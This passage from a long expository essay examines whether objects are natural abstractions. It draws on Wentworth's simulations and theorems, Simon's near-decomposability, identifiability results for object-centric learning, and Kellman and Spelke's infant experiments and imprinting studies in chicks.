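Earlier the same year, Wentworth ran a simulation to find out how large such summaries are, as part of *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. He scattered 50,000 points over a flat area and joined each to its near neighbours. Each point's number was a weighted sum of the numbers at the points feeding into it, plus its own random noise. He chose random weights, scaled so that signals would neither die out quickly nor overwhelm the network. He suggested picturing the network as a solid whose molecules pull on one another while heat shakes them, but the simulation did not include a ball, a pencil or any other distinct object.

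He then picked two regions far apart, one with 109 points and the other with 129, and calculated the covariance between each point in one and each point in the other, which gave a table of 14,061 numbers. Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. Singular value decomposition breaks the table into patterns. Each pattern pairs a weighted sum over the first region with a weighted sum over the second, and its singular value is the covariance between those two sums. If only three singular values differ from zero, three weighted sums over the first region contain all of its information about the second.

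The three largest values were about 599,000, 122 and 0.19, and the fourth was 0.001. Wentworth judged that at most seven were distinguishable from rounding error, and probably only three, so three numbers were nearly as good as 109. He got about three again when he compared the first region with a third one elsewhere, and the two most important sums were almost the same as before, with correlations of about 0.996. Enlarging the region added points to its boundary without making the summary longer. He also tried networks in which any point can link to any other, so that nothing is really far away. The summaries there had about 10 or 12 numbers, and they often differed from one destination to the next.

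The drop from 599,000 to 0.19 is less significant than it looks, because covariances depend on units and on how much each quantity varies. A pattern with a small singular value can still carry several bits of information if its quantities vary little. The number of values that are exactly zero doesn't depend on units, but in exact arithmetic most of the later values would probably be tiny rather than zero. The count of three therefore depends on a tolerance, as the edge of the chair did.

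Wentworth had hoped to extend the method to chaotic systems by treating small regions as approximately linear. Six months into the project, he reported in *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis project update* that this doesn't work, because one can't tell from a small region which information chaos will erase. Billiard balls are chaotic in this way, so the simulation is weaker evidence about them than about a wobbling block of jelly.

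Wentworth's test also has a problem as evidence about objects. He placed his regions at random, and nearly all of them had small summaries unless they were too close together. If any patch of a uniform mesh passes the test, passing can't be what distinguishes a ball from a bad candidate such as "the left half of the ball plus some air".

### Strong links inside, weak links outside

An older idea from the economist Herbert Simon does pick out boundaries. In his 1962 essay "The Architecture of Complexity", he called a system nearly decomposable if parts of the same component interact much more strongly than parts of different components. In the short run, each component behaves almost independently of the others. In the long run, it depends on them only through aggregates such as averages.

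Simon's example was heat in a building with thin partitions between cubicles and thick walls between rooms. Suppose there are two rooms with two cubicles each. A cubicle's temperature moves towards that of the other cubicle in its room at a rate of 100 percent of the difference per hour, and towards that of its neighbour through the wall at 1 percent per hour. A temperature difference within a room halves every 21 minutes, while a difference between the rooms takes about 35 hours to halve. If both differences start at 10 degrees, after three hours the cubicles in a room are within 0.03 degrees of each other, but the rooms are still 9.4 degrees apart. Someone in one room who wants to predict its temperature now needs just one number about the other room. One number would still be enough if the other room had a thousand cubicles, as long as they mixed as quickly.

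On the billiard table, this criterion counts a whole ball as an object but not half a ball, as defenders of natural abstractions want. Chemical bonds constantly hold the two halves of a ball together, so nobody can predict how one half will move while ignoring the other. Two colliding balls touch for less than a millisecond. The front half of a chair fails for the same reason as half a ball, even though it passed every test of shared information.

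But the answer depends on how long one watches. After two weeks the two rooms are at almost the same temperature, and the whole building can be treated as one component. While someone is writing, the pencil interacts more strongly with the fingers than with anything else in the room, so the rule favours treating pencil and hand as a single object. A defender can reply that most of the time the pencil is not in anyone's hand. This seems fair, but then the boundary comes from a long history of interactions, which a learner has to observe or infer.

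### Light, heat and the writing on a pencil

Objects also act on their surroundings without touching them, and the eleven numbers don't cover all of these effects. The shadow of an opaque ball depends on the ball's position and radius, which are already on the list. Accounting for heat mostly requires adding the ball's temperature. In *The Telephone Theorem*, Wentworth describes measuring a toaster's temperature from the air some distance away. One can correct for the air being cooler than the toaster, because the difference is predictable, but not for the noise added by small air currents. The sound of two balls colliding depends mainly on how fast they met, though a crack in one of them might change it.

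Light carries far more information. A person with good eyesight can distinguish details about one arcminute apart, which is 0.15 mm at half a metre. At that distance, a pencil 175 mm long and 7 mm wide has about 58,000 distinguishable spots, enough to show the lettering, the grain and the tooth marks. From 10 metres there are about 145 spots, and from 100 metres about six. Distance shrinks the summary, as Wentworth's account implies, but gradually. Chan, Lang and Jenner ask whether there are separate levels of abstraction or only a smooth transition from one to the next. In their appendix, *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions*, they suggest looking for plateaus, stretches over which the information hardly falls. The pencil has no obvious plateau for light, though a billiard ball seems to have one for contact, since a player can ignore nearly everything about its atoms but not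 its velocity.

The lettering is a harder case. Suppose the pencil is stamped with a ten-digit phone number, about 33 bits of information. The number makes no difference to a ball that rolls into the pencil. But if somebody reads it and dials, a phone rings in another city, and the number matters more to the person who answers than the pencil's weight or position. So the information about the pencil that is relevant far away can change even when the pencil doesn't.

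Replying to a comment on the project update, Wentworth argued that information at a distance is a property of the universe more than of any observer, like the conservation of energy. On this view, the reader is one more physical system near the pencil. This is consistent, but it makes the summary depend on the pencil's surroundings as well as on the pencil. In the AXRP interview, Daniel Filan raised the similar case of a house with one directional antenna sending out *The Simpsons* and another sending out the heart rates of everyone inside. Wentworth agreed that shells drawn in different directions may give different abstractions. He added that one can instead look for the whole region that shares a piece of information, which for the television signal is a cone of air leading away from the house.

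This is a stronger objection to the idea that the pencil has a single best summary than to the idea that the pencil is a unit. The number moves with the pencil, and anyone who wants to read it has to find the pencil first. That person has a reason to add 33 bits to the description of the pencil, but not to draw its boundary differently.

### Does the summary have to be small?

The telephone theorem doesn't show that the summary is usually small. Wentworth had written that this claim, which he calls abstractability, was "now basically proven", but Chan, Lang and Jenner object that the theorem doesn't address size at all. They note in the appendix that it also holds for chains that preserve everything. If scribes copy a book of a million letters without error for a thousand generations, the surviving summary is all million letters. A reader commenting on *The Telephone Theorem* thought the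 mathematics close to a tautology, because one can always keep the whole distribution P(M₀ | Mₙ), and information that keeps falling but can't go below zero must eventually level off.

Wentworth conceded the point about size, replying that he had been overexcited and had made too strong a claim. His intuitions from physics had led him to assume that there could only be a few conserved quantities, which he now thought was arguably false in general. The claim that summaries are small is then an observation about our world, which is how he had presented it in his talk. He argued in the talk that small summaries must be common, since science couldn't work as it does without them. If the result of an experiment depended on millions of distant details, nobody could repeat it. This is good evidence that many systems have small summaries, although scientists also tend to choose systems that they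 can control with a few variables.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who questioned Wentworth at length about the mathematics, asked what the results implied about ordinary things such as windows. He found that they applied only to infinitely many variables, and there are finitely many windows. He also constructed an example in which the information in the infinite system differs from the limit of the information in larger and larger finite ones, so the infinite case may not be a good guide to a large finite one. Soares suspected that loosening the definition enough to include windows would allow a great many natural abstractions, and that which of them a mind uses would depend on its design, training and goals. Wentworth accepted that the finite case had turned out harder than he expected.

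Later work has addressed finiteness more than size. Chan, Lang and Jenner sketch a newer result of Wentworth's that needs no chain of shells. Suppose 1,000 variables together help to predict a target with an entropy of 20 bits, and we remove them one at a time, always choosing the variable whose removal loses the most information about the target. The total loss can't exceed 20 bits, so at some step, removing any one variable loses at most 0.02 bits. The information that the remaining variables contain about the target then barely depends on any one of them. But they may contain none, for example if a single variable held all the information and was removed first.

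In *The Lightcone Theorem* (2023), Wentworth proposed a better foundation. His construction starts with a complete state of a network and resamples its variables at random for T rounds, redrawing each one based on its neighbours. Influence spreads by at most one link per round, so any two regions more than 2T links apart are independent given the starting state. This holds exactly in finite networks, but the starting state is as large as the network. The theorems about natural latents also cover finite systems and have explicit error bounds, but they don't limit the size of the latent either.

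Wentworth returned to the billiard balls in *Maybe insensitive functions are a natural ontology generator*, which explains why so little information survives. If a function that turns a million bits into a single yes or no is chosen at random, someone who knows the function and all but 50 of the input bits has, on average, less than 10⁻¹⁵ bits of information about the answer. The missing bits leave 2⁵⁰ possible inputs, and about half of them give each answer. Nearly all such functions are like this. The further ahead one predicts the motion of balls colliding in a box, the more decimal places of their starting positions matter, which has much the same effect even though the laws of motion aren't random functions. Energy and other conserved quantities are exceptions. Wentworth concludes that the theory needs a thorough account of which functions are insensitive in this way. Such an account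 might also show how many exceptions a given system has, and so how large its summary must be.

Simon's idea gives part of the answer for solid objects. When one ball hits another, both vibrate, but the strong bonds inside each ball damp the vibrations within a fraction of a second. Only the motion of the ball as a whole lasts long enough to matter at the next collision, and a few numbers describe that motion however many atoms the ball contains. This argument gives a small summary only for matter that already comes in tightly bound lumps.

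## Images made of separate shapes: when objects can be recovered

A learner with a camera receives only pixels and has to work out from them what objects were in front of the lens. *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations* (Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) proves a theorem about when a learner can do this without anyone labelling the objects. The paper treats each image as the output of a generator, a function that takes a description of a scene and produces an image. The description is a list of latents, such as positions, sizes and colours, sorted into slots, one for each object. The learner sees only the images and tries to recover the slots.

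### Images alone don't settle the description

Suppose every image shows two balls on separate rails, and their positions a and b are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A learner could also describe these images with u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (a − b)/√2, which are also independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A generator that computes a and b from u and v and then draws the balls produces the same images with the same frequencies, so more images won't help the learner choose between the two descriptions. The same construction works for latents with other distributions, because one can stretch each latent into a normal one, rotate the pair and stretch the results back.

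This is a general problem for unsupervised learning, which uses data without labels. If f is the generator and h is any smooth, reversible scrambling of the latents, then f∘h⁻¹ makes the same image from the scrambled latents h(z) as f makes from z. Brady and colleagues build on proofs by Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999) and Locatello and colleagues (2019) that nobody can recover the true latents without further assumptions. Most earlier work restricted how the latents vary, for example by assuming that they are independent once some extra variable is known. Brady and colleagues instead restrict the generator, and they let the latents depend on one another in any way as long as every combination of values has some chance of occurring.

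### Two conditions on the generator

Their first condition is compositionality: each pixel depends on at most one slot. Let I_k(z) be the set of pixels that change when slot k changes slightly in scene z,

I_k(z) = { n : ∂fₙ/∂z_k ≠ 0 }.

The generator is compositional if, in each scene, these sets do not overlap for different slots. The sets may differ from one scene to the next, so an object can move.

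Compositionality alone would allow one slot to describe both a cup and a ball, as long as no other slot affected their pixels. The second condition, irreducibility, prevents this. It uses the Jacobian, a table with a row for each pixel and a column for each latent, whose entries say how fast the pixel changes as the latent changes. The rank of a group of rows is the number of independent ways in which those pixels can change. If we divide an object's pixels into two groups, S₁ and S₂, then

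rank(S₁ ∪ S₂) ≤ rank(S₁) + rank(S₂).

When the two sides are equal, drawing the groups together takes as many latents as drawing them separately, so the groups share no information in Brady and colleagues' sense. An object is irreducible if the left side is smaller however the object is divided.

An image with four pixels is enough to see this at work. Pixels 1 and 2 form a short bar with a single latent, its brightness z₁, and pixel 2 is always half as bright as pixel 1. Pixels 3 and 4 are two dots with their own brightnesses, z₂ and z₃. The Jacobian is:

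| Pixel | z₁ | z₂ | z₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (bar) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 (bar) | ½ | 0 | 0 |
| 3 (dot) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 (dot) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The bar's two pixels have rank 1 each, and together they also have rank 1. Since 1 is less than 1 + 1, the bar is one object. The two dots also have rank 1 each, but together they have rank 2, so they are two objects, and a slot that contained both would be reducible.

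Changing the latents can't make the two dots count as a single object. Suppose we describe the dots by their average m and half their difference d, so that pixel 3 is m + d and pixel 4 is m − d. Both latents now affect both pixels, but the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) still have rank 2. But if the camera recorded the sum and difference of pixels 1 and 3 instead of the pixels themselves, both readings would depend on the bar and on a dot, and compositionality would fail. The theorem therefore takes the pixels as given, much as the test for natural latents takes the parts as given.

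Brady and colleagues also point out that an object with several latents needs more pixels than latents. If the bar had a second latent that changed the brightness of one end relative to the other, its two pixels could vary independently and would count as two dots. A bar of four pixels with the same two latents would count as one object, because any two of its pixels determine both latents. Dividing it into one pixel and three gives parts of rank 1 and 2, and dividing it into two pairs gives parts of rank 2 each. In both cases the ranks add up to more than the whole bar's rank of 2.

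### Half a chair fails this test

We can use irreducibility to determine whether half a chair is a whole object, which we couldn't do with shared information. If only the chair's position and orientation vary, the front half, the back half and the whole chair each have rank 6. Since 6 is less than 6 + 6, the front half is only part of an object. This conclusion doesn't require a tolerance.

But the test can give odd results because it is all or nothing. Suppose one leg sits in a worn socket where it can shift and turn slightly in every direction. The leg then needs six numbers of its own, so the chair and leg together have rank 6 + 6 = 12, and the leg counts as a separate object even if it can move by only a micrometre. A leg that folds on a hinge adds only one number, for a total of 7, so it counts as part of the chair however far it swings. Rank counts the ways things can move but doesn't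 measure how far they move. For the loose leg, shared information seems the better guide, since it falls gradually as the joint gets looser.

The two tests also disagree about the bicycle chain. The shared-information test gave overlapping stretches of chain, none of them best. Irreducibility requires only that the two sides of every cut have something in common. Neighbouring links always share the position of the joint between them, so the whole chain is one object by this test, whatever its length.

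### The theorem, by counting latents

Suppose the true generator is compositional and irreducible, with K slots of M latents each. Suppose also that the learner has an encoder, which turns images into latents, and a decoder, which turns latents back into images, and that each exactly reverses the other. The learner's decoder is also compositional, with as many slots and latents as the true generator. Then, by the theorem, each of the learner's slots is a reversible function of exactly one true slot. The learner may number the objects differently or use other coordinates within a slot, such as a distance and an angle instead of two distances, but it can't mix two objects in one slot.

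The proof works by counting how many latents it takes to draw each set of pixels. The learner and the true generator make the same images, so any set of pixels has the same rank in both. Each complete object has rank M, because the image must reveal all KM latents and no object can contribute more than M of them. Now suppose that one of the learner's slots draws pixels of both a cup and a ball. There are two cases to rule out:

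- The slot draws the whole cup and some of the ball. The cup takes M latents and the ball's pixels take at least one more, but the slot has only M.
- The slot draws only part of each, so other slots draw the rest of the cup. A compositional decoder uses separate latents for pixels in different slots, so the ranks of the two parts of the cup must add up to M. But irreducibility says that they add up to more than M.

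For example, suppose a cup has three latents, two for its position and one for its colour, and either half of the cup reveals all three. Drawing the halves from different slots would take six latents, and the model doesn't have three spare latents.

This rules out the program that stores "half the cup plus a corner of the table" along with a list of corrections. Pixels on the other half of the cup depend on both the stored position and a correction. If the position and the correction are in different slots, the decoder isn't compositional. Among learners that explain each pixel with one slot and have no spare latents, the division into objects is unique. The theorems about natural latents don't establish this, since they compare learners that already agree on the parts.

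A learner can predict accurately without following the rule of one slot per pixel, so why it should follow the rule is a separate question. Real models usually have more latents than they need. The theorem also requires a reversible generator, but most generators that treat their slots alike aren't reversible, because swapping the contents of two slots leaves the image unchanged. Brady and colleagues expected that the theorem could be adapted to such generators.

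### 180 small models and three larger ones

To train a learner to be compositional, one needs a measure of how far it falls short. Brady and colleagues use the compositional contrast,

C = Σₙ Σ_{k<j} ‖∂fₙ/∂z_k‖ · ‖∂fₙ/∂z_j‖,

which multiplies each pixel's sensitivity to one slot by its sensitivity to another and adds up the products over all pixels and pairs of slots. It is zero only if no pixel depends on two slots. They prove that a learner has separated the objects if both this contrast and its reconstruction error, the difference between the original images and the decoder's versions, are zero.

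The first experiment used lists of numbers rather than pictures. A small random neural network turned the three latents of each slot into 20 numbers, so scenes with 2, 3 or 5 slots had 40, 60 or 100 numbers. The team trained 180 models, using ten random starts for each combination of the three scene sizes and six weights on the contrast.

They graded the models with a slot identifiability score. For each true slot, they measured how well the best-matching learned slot predicted its latents, using R², the share of the variation a prediction explains. They then subtracted the best R² that the same learned slot achieved for any other object. A slot that predicts the cup with an R² of 0.95 and the table with 0.30 would score 0.65. Models with low reconstruction error and low contrast had high scores, while those with low reconstruction error but high contrast scored lower. The pattern was similar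 when the true slots were correlated, although they had to drop the subtraction there because knowing one object then helps predict another even in a perfect model.

This shows that ordinary training can find the solution the theorem describes. It is weak evidence about objects, because the data met both conditions by design and the training rewarded compositionality directly.

The second experiment is more informative because the models were not explicitly trained to minimise the contrast. The images showed 2 to 4 coloured shapes on a black background, sometimes partly hiding one another. The team trained three kinds of slot model, which are neural networks that describe a scene using several slots. These were MONet, Slot Attention and an additive autoencoder, which renders each slot separately and adds up the results. The contrast fell during training in all three, and models with a lower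 contrast and reconstruction error tended to score higher.

These models had 64 latents for scenes with at most 20, so the counting argument didn't strictly apply to them. Their slots also contained some information about other objects, which the decoders apparently ignored. A slot model can therefore outline a cup accurately while its "cup" slot also describes part of the ball. Comparing outlines to test for convergence would not detect this extra information.

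### A cup makes a table more likely

Some earlier researchers defined an object statistically, as a group of pixels that depend on each other but are independent of the pixels of other objects. Brady and colleagues reject this definition because a picture that contains a coffee cup is more likely to contain a table, even though the cup and table are separate objects.

The dependence can be small or large. If half of 1,000 photographs contain a table, and there are cups in 200 of the photographs with tables and 20 of those without, then learning whether a photograph contains a cup gives about 0.15 bits of information about whether it contains a table. That may be too little to matter, but heights can share much more information. If the cups always stand on the tables, and the tables' heights vary with a standard deviation of 100 mm, then readings of the cup's base and the tabletop that are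 each accurate to 1 mm share about 6.1 bits, as much as two parts of the block on the rail shared. A test based only on correlations between heights would therefore classify the cup and the table as one object.

The rank test separates the cup from the table if the generator can raise the cup without moving the table. The test depends on what would change if one latent changed, not on how often that happens. Correlations depend on how people usually arrange their kitchens. The calculations of shared information for the chair do too, so they are reliable only when the scenes include enough separate movement. Watching for longer would help, since somebody eventually picks up the cup. But if no scene ever shows a cup above or below the tabletop, the two heights are one latent that affects both objects, and the rank test can't separate them either.

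In *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning*, Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues (2023) studied how independently objects must move in the training images for a learner to recover them. In one example, the images show a triangle and a circle that differ only in height. The training images include every height of each shape but only some of the combinations, so the two heights can be almost perfectly correlated. They proved that a compositional autoencoder still recovers the two slots, one for each shape, provided that any scene midway between two training scenes could also appear in training.

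An additive decoder also draws unseen combinations correctly. The encoder may still encode them incorrectly, so Wiedemer and colleagues recombine slots from different images, decode them into new scenes, and train the encoder to recover the recombined slots from those scenes. This suggests a reason for a learner to represent objects separately. If it has learned the triangle and the circle separately, it can handle a pair it has never seen, but if it mixes them, it may have to learn every pair.

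### When objects affect each other's pixels

Few real photographs meet the condition of one slot per pixel, because objects cast shadows on one another and reflect one another. In *Interaction Asymmetry*, Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2024) replaced it with the weaker principle that parts of the same concept interact in more complex ways than parts of different concepts. They point out that one can't move the front half of a car without the back half and still have a car, but the car can move without changing the street. A cylinder reflected in a shiny cube affects the cube's pixels, but only in a fairly simple way.

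They measure complexity by what one latent can influence. Take a pixel whose brightness depends on a latent a of one object and a latent b of another:

- At order 0, the objects don't interact, so the pixel depends on a or on b but never on both. This is compositionality.
- At order 1, both may affect the pixel, but a can't change the effect of b. The mixed second derivative ∂²f/∂a∂b is zero, so the pixel has the form g(a) + h(b), like a spot on a wall lit by two lamps.
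- At order 2, a may change the effect of b, but only at a constant rate. Mixed third derivatives are zero, and the pixel may include a term such as a·b. An example is a wall of brightness b behind tinted glass that lets through a fraction a of the light.

A generator with interactions of at most order n between slots is a sum of one function per slot plus a polynomial of degree at most n that can mix latents from different slots. Interaction asymmetry holds if, for some n, different slots interact at order n or less, but the two parts of a slot interact at order n + 1 however the slot is divided. For n = 0 this is equivalent to the two conditions of the 2023 theorem. Brady and colleagues prove that a learner can recover the slots for n = 0, 1 and 2, given further technical conditions, and they expect the same for higher orders.

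They then trained an autoencoder built from Transformers, the networks behind most language models, with two penalties. One discourages the decoder from using more than one slot for a pixel, and the other discourages it from using more latents than it needs. They tested it on Sprites, images of 2 to 4 flat shapes that rarely overlap, and on CLEVR6, images of 2 to 6 rendered solids with shadows and reflections. In each pair of scores below, the first measures how well the slots match the true objects, and the second measures how completely a single slot controls each pixel. Both are percentages, averaged over three runs.

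| Model | Sprites: match / one slot per pixel | CLEVR6: match / one slot per pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Slot Attention, slots drawn separately | 89.2 / 91.4 | 97.0 / 95.3 |
| Slot Attention, Transformer decoder | 90.1 / 73.6 | 95.4 / 63.1 |
| Transformer, no penalties | 80.5 / 57.0 | 92.7 / 54.8 |
| Transformer, interaction penalty only | 82.8 / 73.8 | 79.2 / 51.6 |
| Transformer, latent penalty only | 92.6 / 92.8 | 96.6 / 80.3 |
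| Transformer, both penalties | 93.6 / 95.0 | 96.5 / 83.8 |

Most of the improvement came from the penalty on latents. Without it, the interaction penalty helped slightly on Sprites and worsened the match on CLEVR6, although the CLEVR6 runs varied a lot. This fits the proof of the original theorem, in which mixing objects fails because it uses too many latents. The model in the first row has the best scores on CLEVR6, but it draws the slots separately and so can't reproduce reflections between objects, while the Transformer with both penalties does. A high score for one slot per pixel can therefore mean that a model has left out real effects such as reflections.

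A general-purpose network with two mild penalties divides these scenes up about as well as networks designed to find objects, which is encouraging for defenders of natural abstractions. But all these models learned from the same kind of image, and people designed each of them to have slots.

### Reflections, tinted glass and hidden edges

Even order 2 leaves out much of what happens in a photograph. If a ball rolls behind the tinted glass, a pixel in its path stays the same until the ball arrives, then changes, then changes back. How much it changes depends on the tint, so the ball and the glass interact at that pixel. But the theorem allows only polynomial interactions, and a polynomial that is constant over an interval is constant everywhere, so a higher order wouldn't help. A moving reflection causes the same problem, so the CLEVR6 results are evidence about the training method in conditions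 the theorem doesn't strictly cover.

Occlusion, when one object hides part of another, complicates recovery. When an opaque cup stands in front of a ball, most pixels show only one of them, but a pixel on the cup's edge mixes light from both and so depends on both positions. If the cup hides the ball completely, the image doesn't determine where the ball is, so no encoder can recover its position.

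In *Mechanistic Independence*, Matthes, Han and Shen (2025) limit how much objects' pixels overlap instead of how the objects interact in the shared pixels. In one version, the sets of pixels that two objects' latents affect may overlap, as long as neither set contains the other. A ball that casts a shadow on a cup meets this condition, since moving the ball also changes pixels away from the cup. An object visible only in a mirror doesn't, because the mirror's latents also affect all of its pixels. In another version, the true division into objects must give the Jacobian with the fewest non-zero entries. For objects with one latent each, this is guaranteed if less than half of each object's pixels are shared. Both versions need further conditions, but neither requires the objects to be statistically independent, and some of the results also cover generators that aren't fully reversible.

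Matthes and colleagues also describe objects as the connected parts of a network. In the simplest case, they link two latents whenever both affect the same pixel, and the objects are the groups of latents that stay connected under any choice of coordinates within each object. When overlaps are allowed, they link two latents if the pixels one affects all lie within the pixels the other affects. This makes a logo printed on a mug part of the mug, which seems right, but it also makes the object in the mirror part of the mirror.

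In experiments on artificial data with a controlled amount of overlap, autoencoders trained with a penalty on the compositional contrast still separated the slots when the overlap was small. With more overlap, training more often got stuck in a poor solution. So a learner might fail to find the objects in a cluttered photograph even when the images provably determine them.

### Animals in new places

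Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?*, tested how well separation carries over to new combinations in photorealistic rendered scenes of one or two animals against a background. They left some combinations out of training, such as a penguin in a desert, and counted an answer as correct only if the model identified everything in the scene. All the models they trained from scratch were almost perfect on familiar combinations.

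The models' accuracy on new scenes depended on how the parts of the scene interact. The models were right between 96 and 99.9 percent of the time on new pairs of animals, which never hid one another. These pairs are the order-0 case, in which each pixel depends on at most one animal. Accuracy fell to between 53 and 65 percent for animals with new textures. An animal and its background interact more than two animals in a pair do, since the animal hides whatever is behind it. For animals against new backgrounds, the models trained with labels got almost nothing right, and the one trained without labels got 7.9 percent right.

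Starting from networks that other teams had trained on very large image collections improved the results for new backgrounds. So did using the decoder, either by adjusting the latents until the decoder's picture matched the new image or by training the encoder on recombined scenes, as Wiedemer and colleagues had done. Brady and colleagues explain the advantage of decoders by showing that the right restriction on a decoder has the same simple form for every scene, whereas the restriction on an encoder depends on the shape of the set of possible images, including images the encoder has never seen.

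This supports convergence in the easiest case, where objects do not touch or hide one another and several training methods succeed. In harder cases, what a learner can recognise in a new scene depends a good deal on how it learned, even when it gets every familiar scene right.

### A premise about the world

*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) notes that some researchers in this field appeal to the claim that the physical world is compositional and modular. The theorems can't support that claim because they assume it. They show that a certain kind of learner can recover the objects if the generator has a certain structure, but they don't show that kitchens and streets have such a generator. They also require the structure to hold exactly. Wentworth and Lorell's theorems have error bounds for latents that are only approximately natural, but the 2023 theorem has no such bound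 for a kitchen where every surface reflects a little light onto the others.

The same kind of condition appears outside vision. In *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) prove that, under two conditions, a learner can find a system's high-level variables, such as groups of neurons with a common function, from measurements of its small parts. The conditions are that a few hidden factors carry all the influences between the parts, and that each factor has some "anchor" parts that affect only that factor and others that are affected only by it. Here too, experiments must determine whether a real brain or gene network meets these conditions.

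For objects, the true generator is also hard to specify. A programmer chooses the latents of a rendering program, but nobody chose the latents of a real kitchen. What counts as an object depends on which scenes the generator can produce. If its chairs are always whole, half a chair isn't an object, but if some scenes show chairs sawn in two, the halves can move separately and count as two objects. Physics allows a saw to go through a chair anywhere, so if the generator can produce every physically possible scene, almost any piece of a chair could move separately and count as an object. To keep the chair whole, a defender has to give more weight to the changes that usually happen, which brings back the frequencies that the rank test was meant to avoid.

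## Infants, chicks and a video model: things that move together

People push chairs more often than they saw through them, and when someone pushes a chair, the whole chair moves while the floor stays still. If object boundaries come from ordinary changes like this, any learner that watches things move should find much the same boundaries, whatever kind of brain it has. Psychologists have tested this in infants and newly hatched chicks, and computer scientists can now run a similar test on neural networks trained on video.

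### Spelke's principles

The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke has studied what infants expect objects to do. Spelke (1994) gives three principles:

- Cohesion: a moving object stays connected and keeps its boundaries.
- Continuity: a moving object follows exactly one connected path through space and time, so it can't vanish and reappear elsewhere. Spelke includes solidity here, the rule that two objects can't pass through each other.
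- Contact: objects move together if and only if they touch.

Other writers often count solidity as a fourth principle. Spelke's earlier *Principles of Object Perception* (1990) gives a slightly different four: cohesion, boundedness, rigidity and no action at a distance. Boundedness means that if a path of connected surface joins two points on visible surfaces, they belong to the same object. Spelke wrote that the principles reflect basic constraints on how physical bodies move, which is close to what defenders of natural abstractions believe.

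These rules exclude some of the bad candidates from earlier sections. "Half the cup plus a corner of the table" violates cohesion when someone lifts the cup. The front half of a chair isn't a separate object under the boundedness rule, because connected wood runs from the front to the back. Boundedness therefore serves the same purpose as taking the largest set of parts that share a latent, and it needs no tolerance, but it requires knowing which surfaces are connected. A chair leg glued to the floor looks just like one standing on it, and someone has to push the chair to find out. The contact principle is also too strong if taken literally, since a cup can slide across the table it touches without moving the table.

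Van de Walle, Rubenstein and Spelke (1998) point out that two shadows blend when they meet, and that a shadow can break apart as it passes from one surface to another and can move with an object it isn't touching. If the lamp stays still, one can work out a ball's position from its shadow, so a test of shared information would count the ball and its shadow as one object, while the principles of cohesion and contact count them as separate.

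### A rod behind a block

Kellman and Spelke (1983), in *Perception of Partly Occluded Objects in Infancy*, tested whether infants see a partly hidden thing as one object. In their first experiment, half of the 32 infants, aged about four months, watched a black rod, 53 cm long, slide back and forth behind a wooden block that hid its middle. Infants gradually look less at a display they see repeatedly, and look longer at something new. Once an infant's looking time had fallen by half, the experimenters removed the block and showed two displays in turn, a complete rod and a rod with a 10 cm gap where the block had been. Infants should look longer at the rod with the gap if they had perceived one long rod behind the block, and longer at the complete rod if they had perceived two short ones.

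The infants looked 32.2 seconds longer at the broken rod than they had at the last showing of the original display. For the complete rod, the increase was 0.6 seconds. The other 16 infants had first seen a display in which only the top of the rod moved, and they showed no preference. For half of the infants, the rod behind the block was two separate pieces that the experimenters moved together.

Later experiments in the same paper changed what moved and what the ends looked like. Each row of the table is for 16 infants.

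| First display | Extra looking at the complete version (seconds) | Extra looking at the broken version (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Rod moves, block still | 0.6 | 32.2 |
| Only the top of the rod moves | 8.2 | 7.9 |
| Rod and block both still | 3.5 | 4.6 |
| Triangle behind a block, both still | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Rod and block move together | 9.9 | 11.7 |
| Block moves, rod still | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Rod above the block and a speckled red polygon below it, moving together | 5.4 | 19.6 |

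Infants treated the two ends as connected only when both moved together against a still block and background. A matching colour, aligned edges and a simple shape made no difference when nothing moved. When the ends moved together, infants connected them even if one was a black rod and the other a red polygon. In the fifth row, the block moves with the rod, and Kellman and Spelke suggest that infants may then see the two as a single thing. As with the chair bolted to a ship's deck, nothing in the display has separated them.

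The groups were small, and the strong preference for the broken rod appeared in the first pair of test trials but not the second. However, the polygon result and the follow-up studies make chance a less likely explanation. Kellman, Spelke and Short (1986), in *Infant perception of object unity from translatory motion in depth and vertical translation*, found that infants also perceive the rod as one object when it moves vertically, or towards or away from them. Kellman, Gleitman and Spelke (1987) separated the motion of an object from the motion of its image by moving the infant's chair. A still rod then sweeps across the infant's view, while a rod that moves with the chair doesn't. The researchers concluded that infants rely on how surfaces move through the room. This matters for convergence, because an animal with quite different eyes could pick up the same motion.

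Kellman and Spelke asked ten students to rate, from −4 to 4, how sure they were that the two ends were connected. The students rated the moving rod and polygon lower than the motionless rod, so for these adults shape and colour outweighed common motion. *Gestalt relations and object perception* (Spelke, Breinlinger and colleagues, 1993) reports that young infants don't appear to use similar surfaces, smoothly continuing edges or regular shapes to find the boundary between two touching objects. Kellman and Spelke suggest that children may learn later that things which hold together also tend to have regular shapes and colours.

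They also proposed that the idea of an object is unlearned, because four-month-olds can barely reach for things and so can't have learned it by handling them. But infants may have learned it by watching. In 1990 Alan Slater and colleagues showed newborns a moving, partly hidden rod. Unlike the four-month-olds, the newborns then looked longer at a complete rod, as if they had seen two pieces before. In 1995 Scott Johnson and Richard Aslin found that two-month-olds can see the rod as whole if the block hiding part of it is narrow enough. Infants might be learning a rule about objects during those months, or their eyes and brains might only be getting better at detecting motion.

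### Chicks that have seen one thing

By four months, an infant has seen more than any experimenter could record, but an experimenter can control everything a chick sees from hatching. Chicks can walk and see within hours, and they imprint on the first conspicuous thing they see, staying close to it as they would to a hen. The experimenter can then measure which of two displays a chick approaches.

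In 1995 Lucia Regolin and Giorgio Vallortigara raised chicks with a partly covered red cardboard triangle. Given a choice a few days later, the chicks preferred a complete triangle to one in pieces. Lea, Slater and Ryan ran a version of the rod experiment the following year, and chicks that had imprinted on a moving, partly hidden rod went to the complete rod. Chicks therefore treat a partly hidden object as complete within days of hatching, which newborn humans don't.

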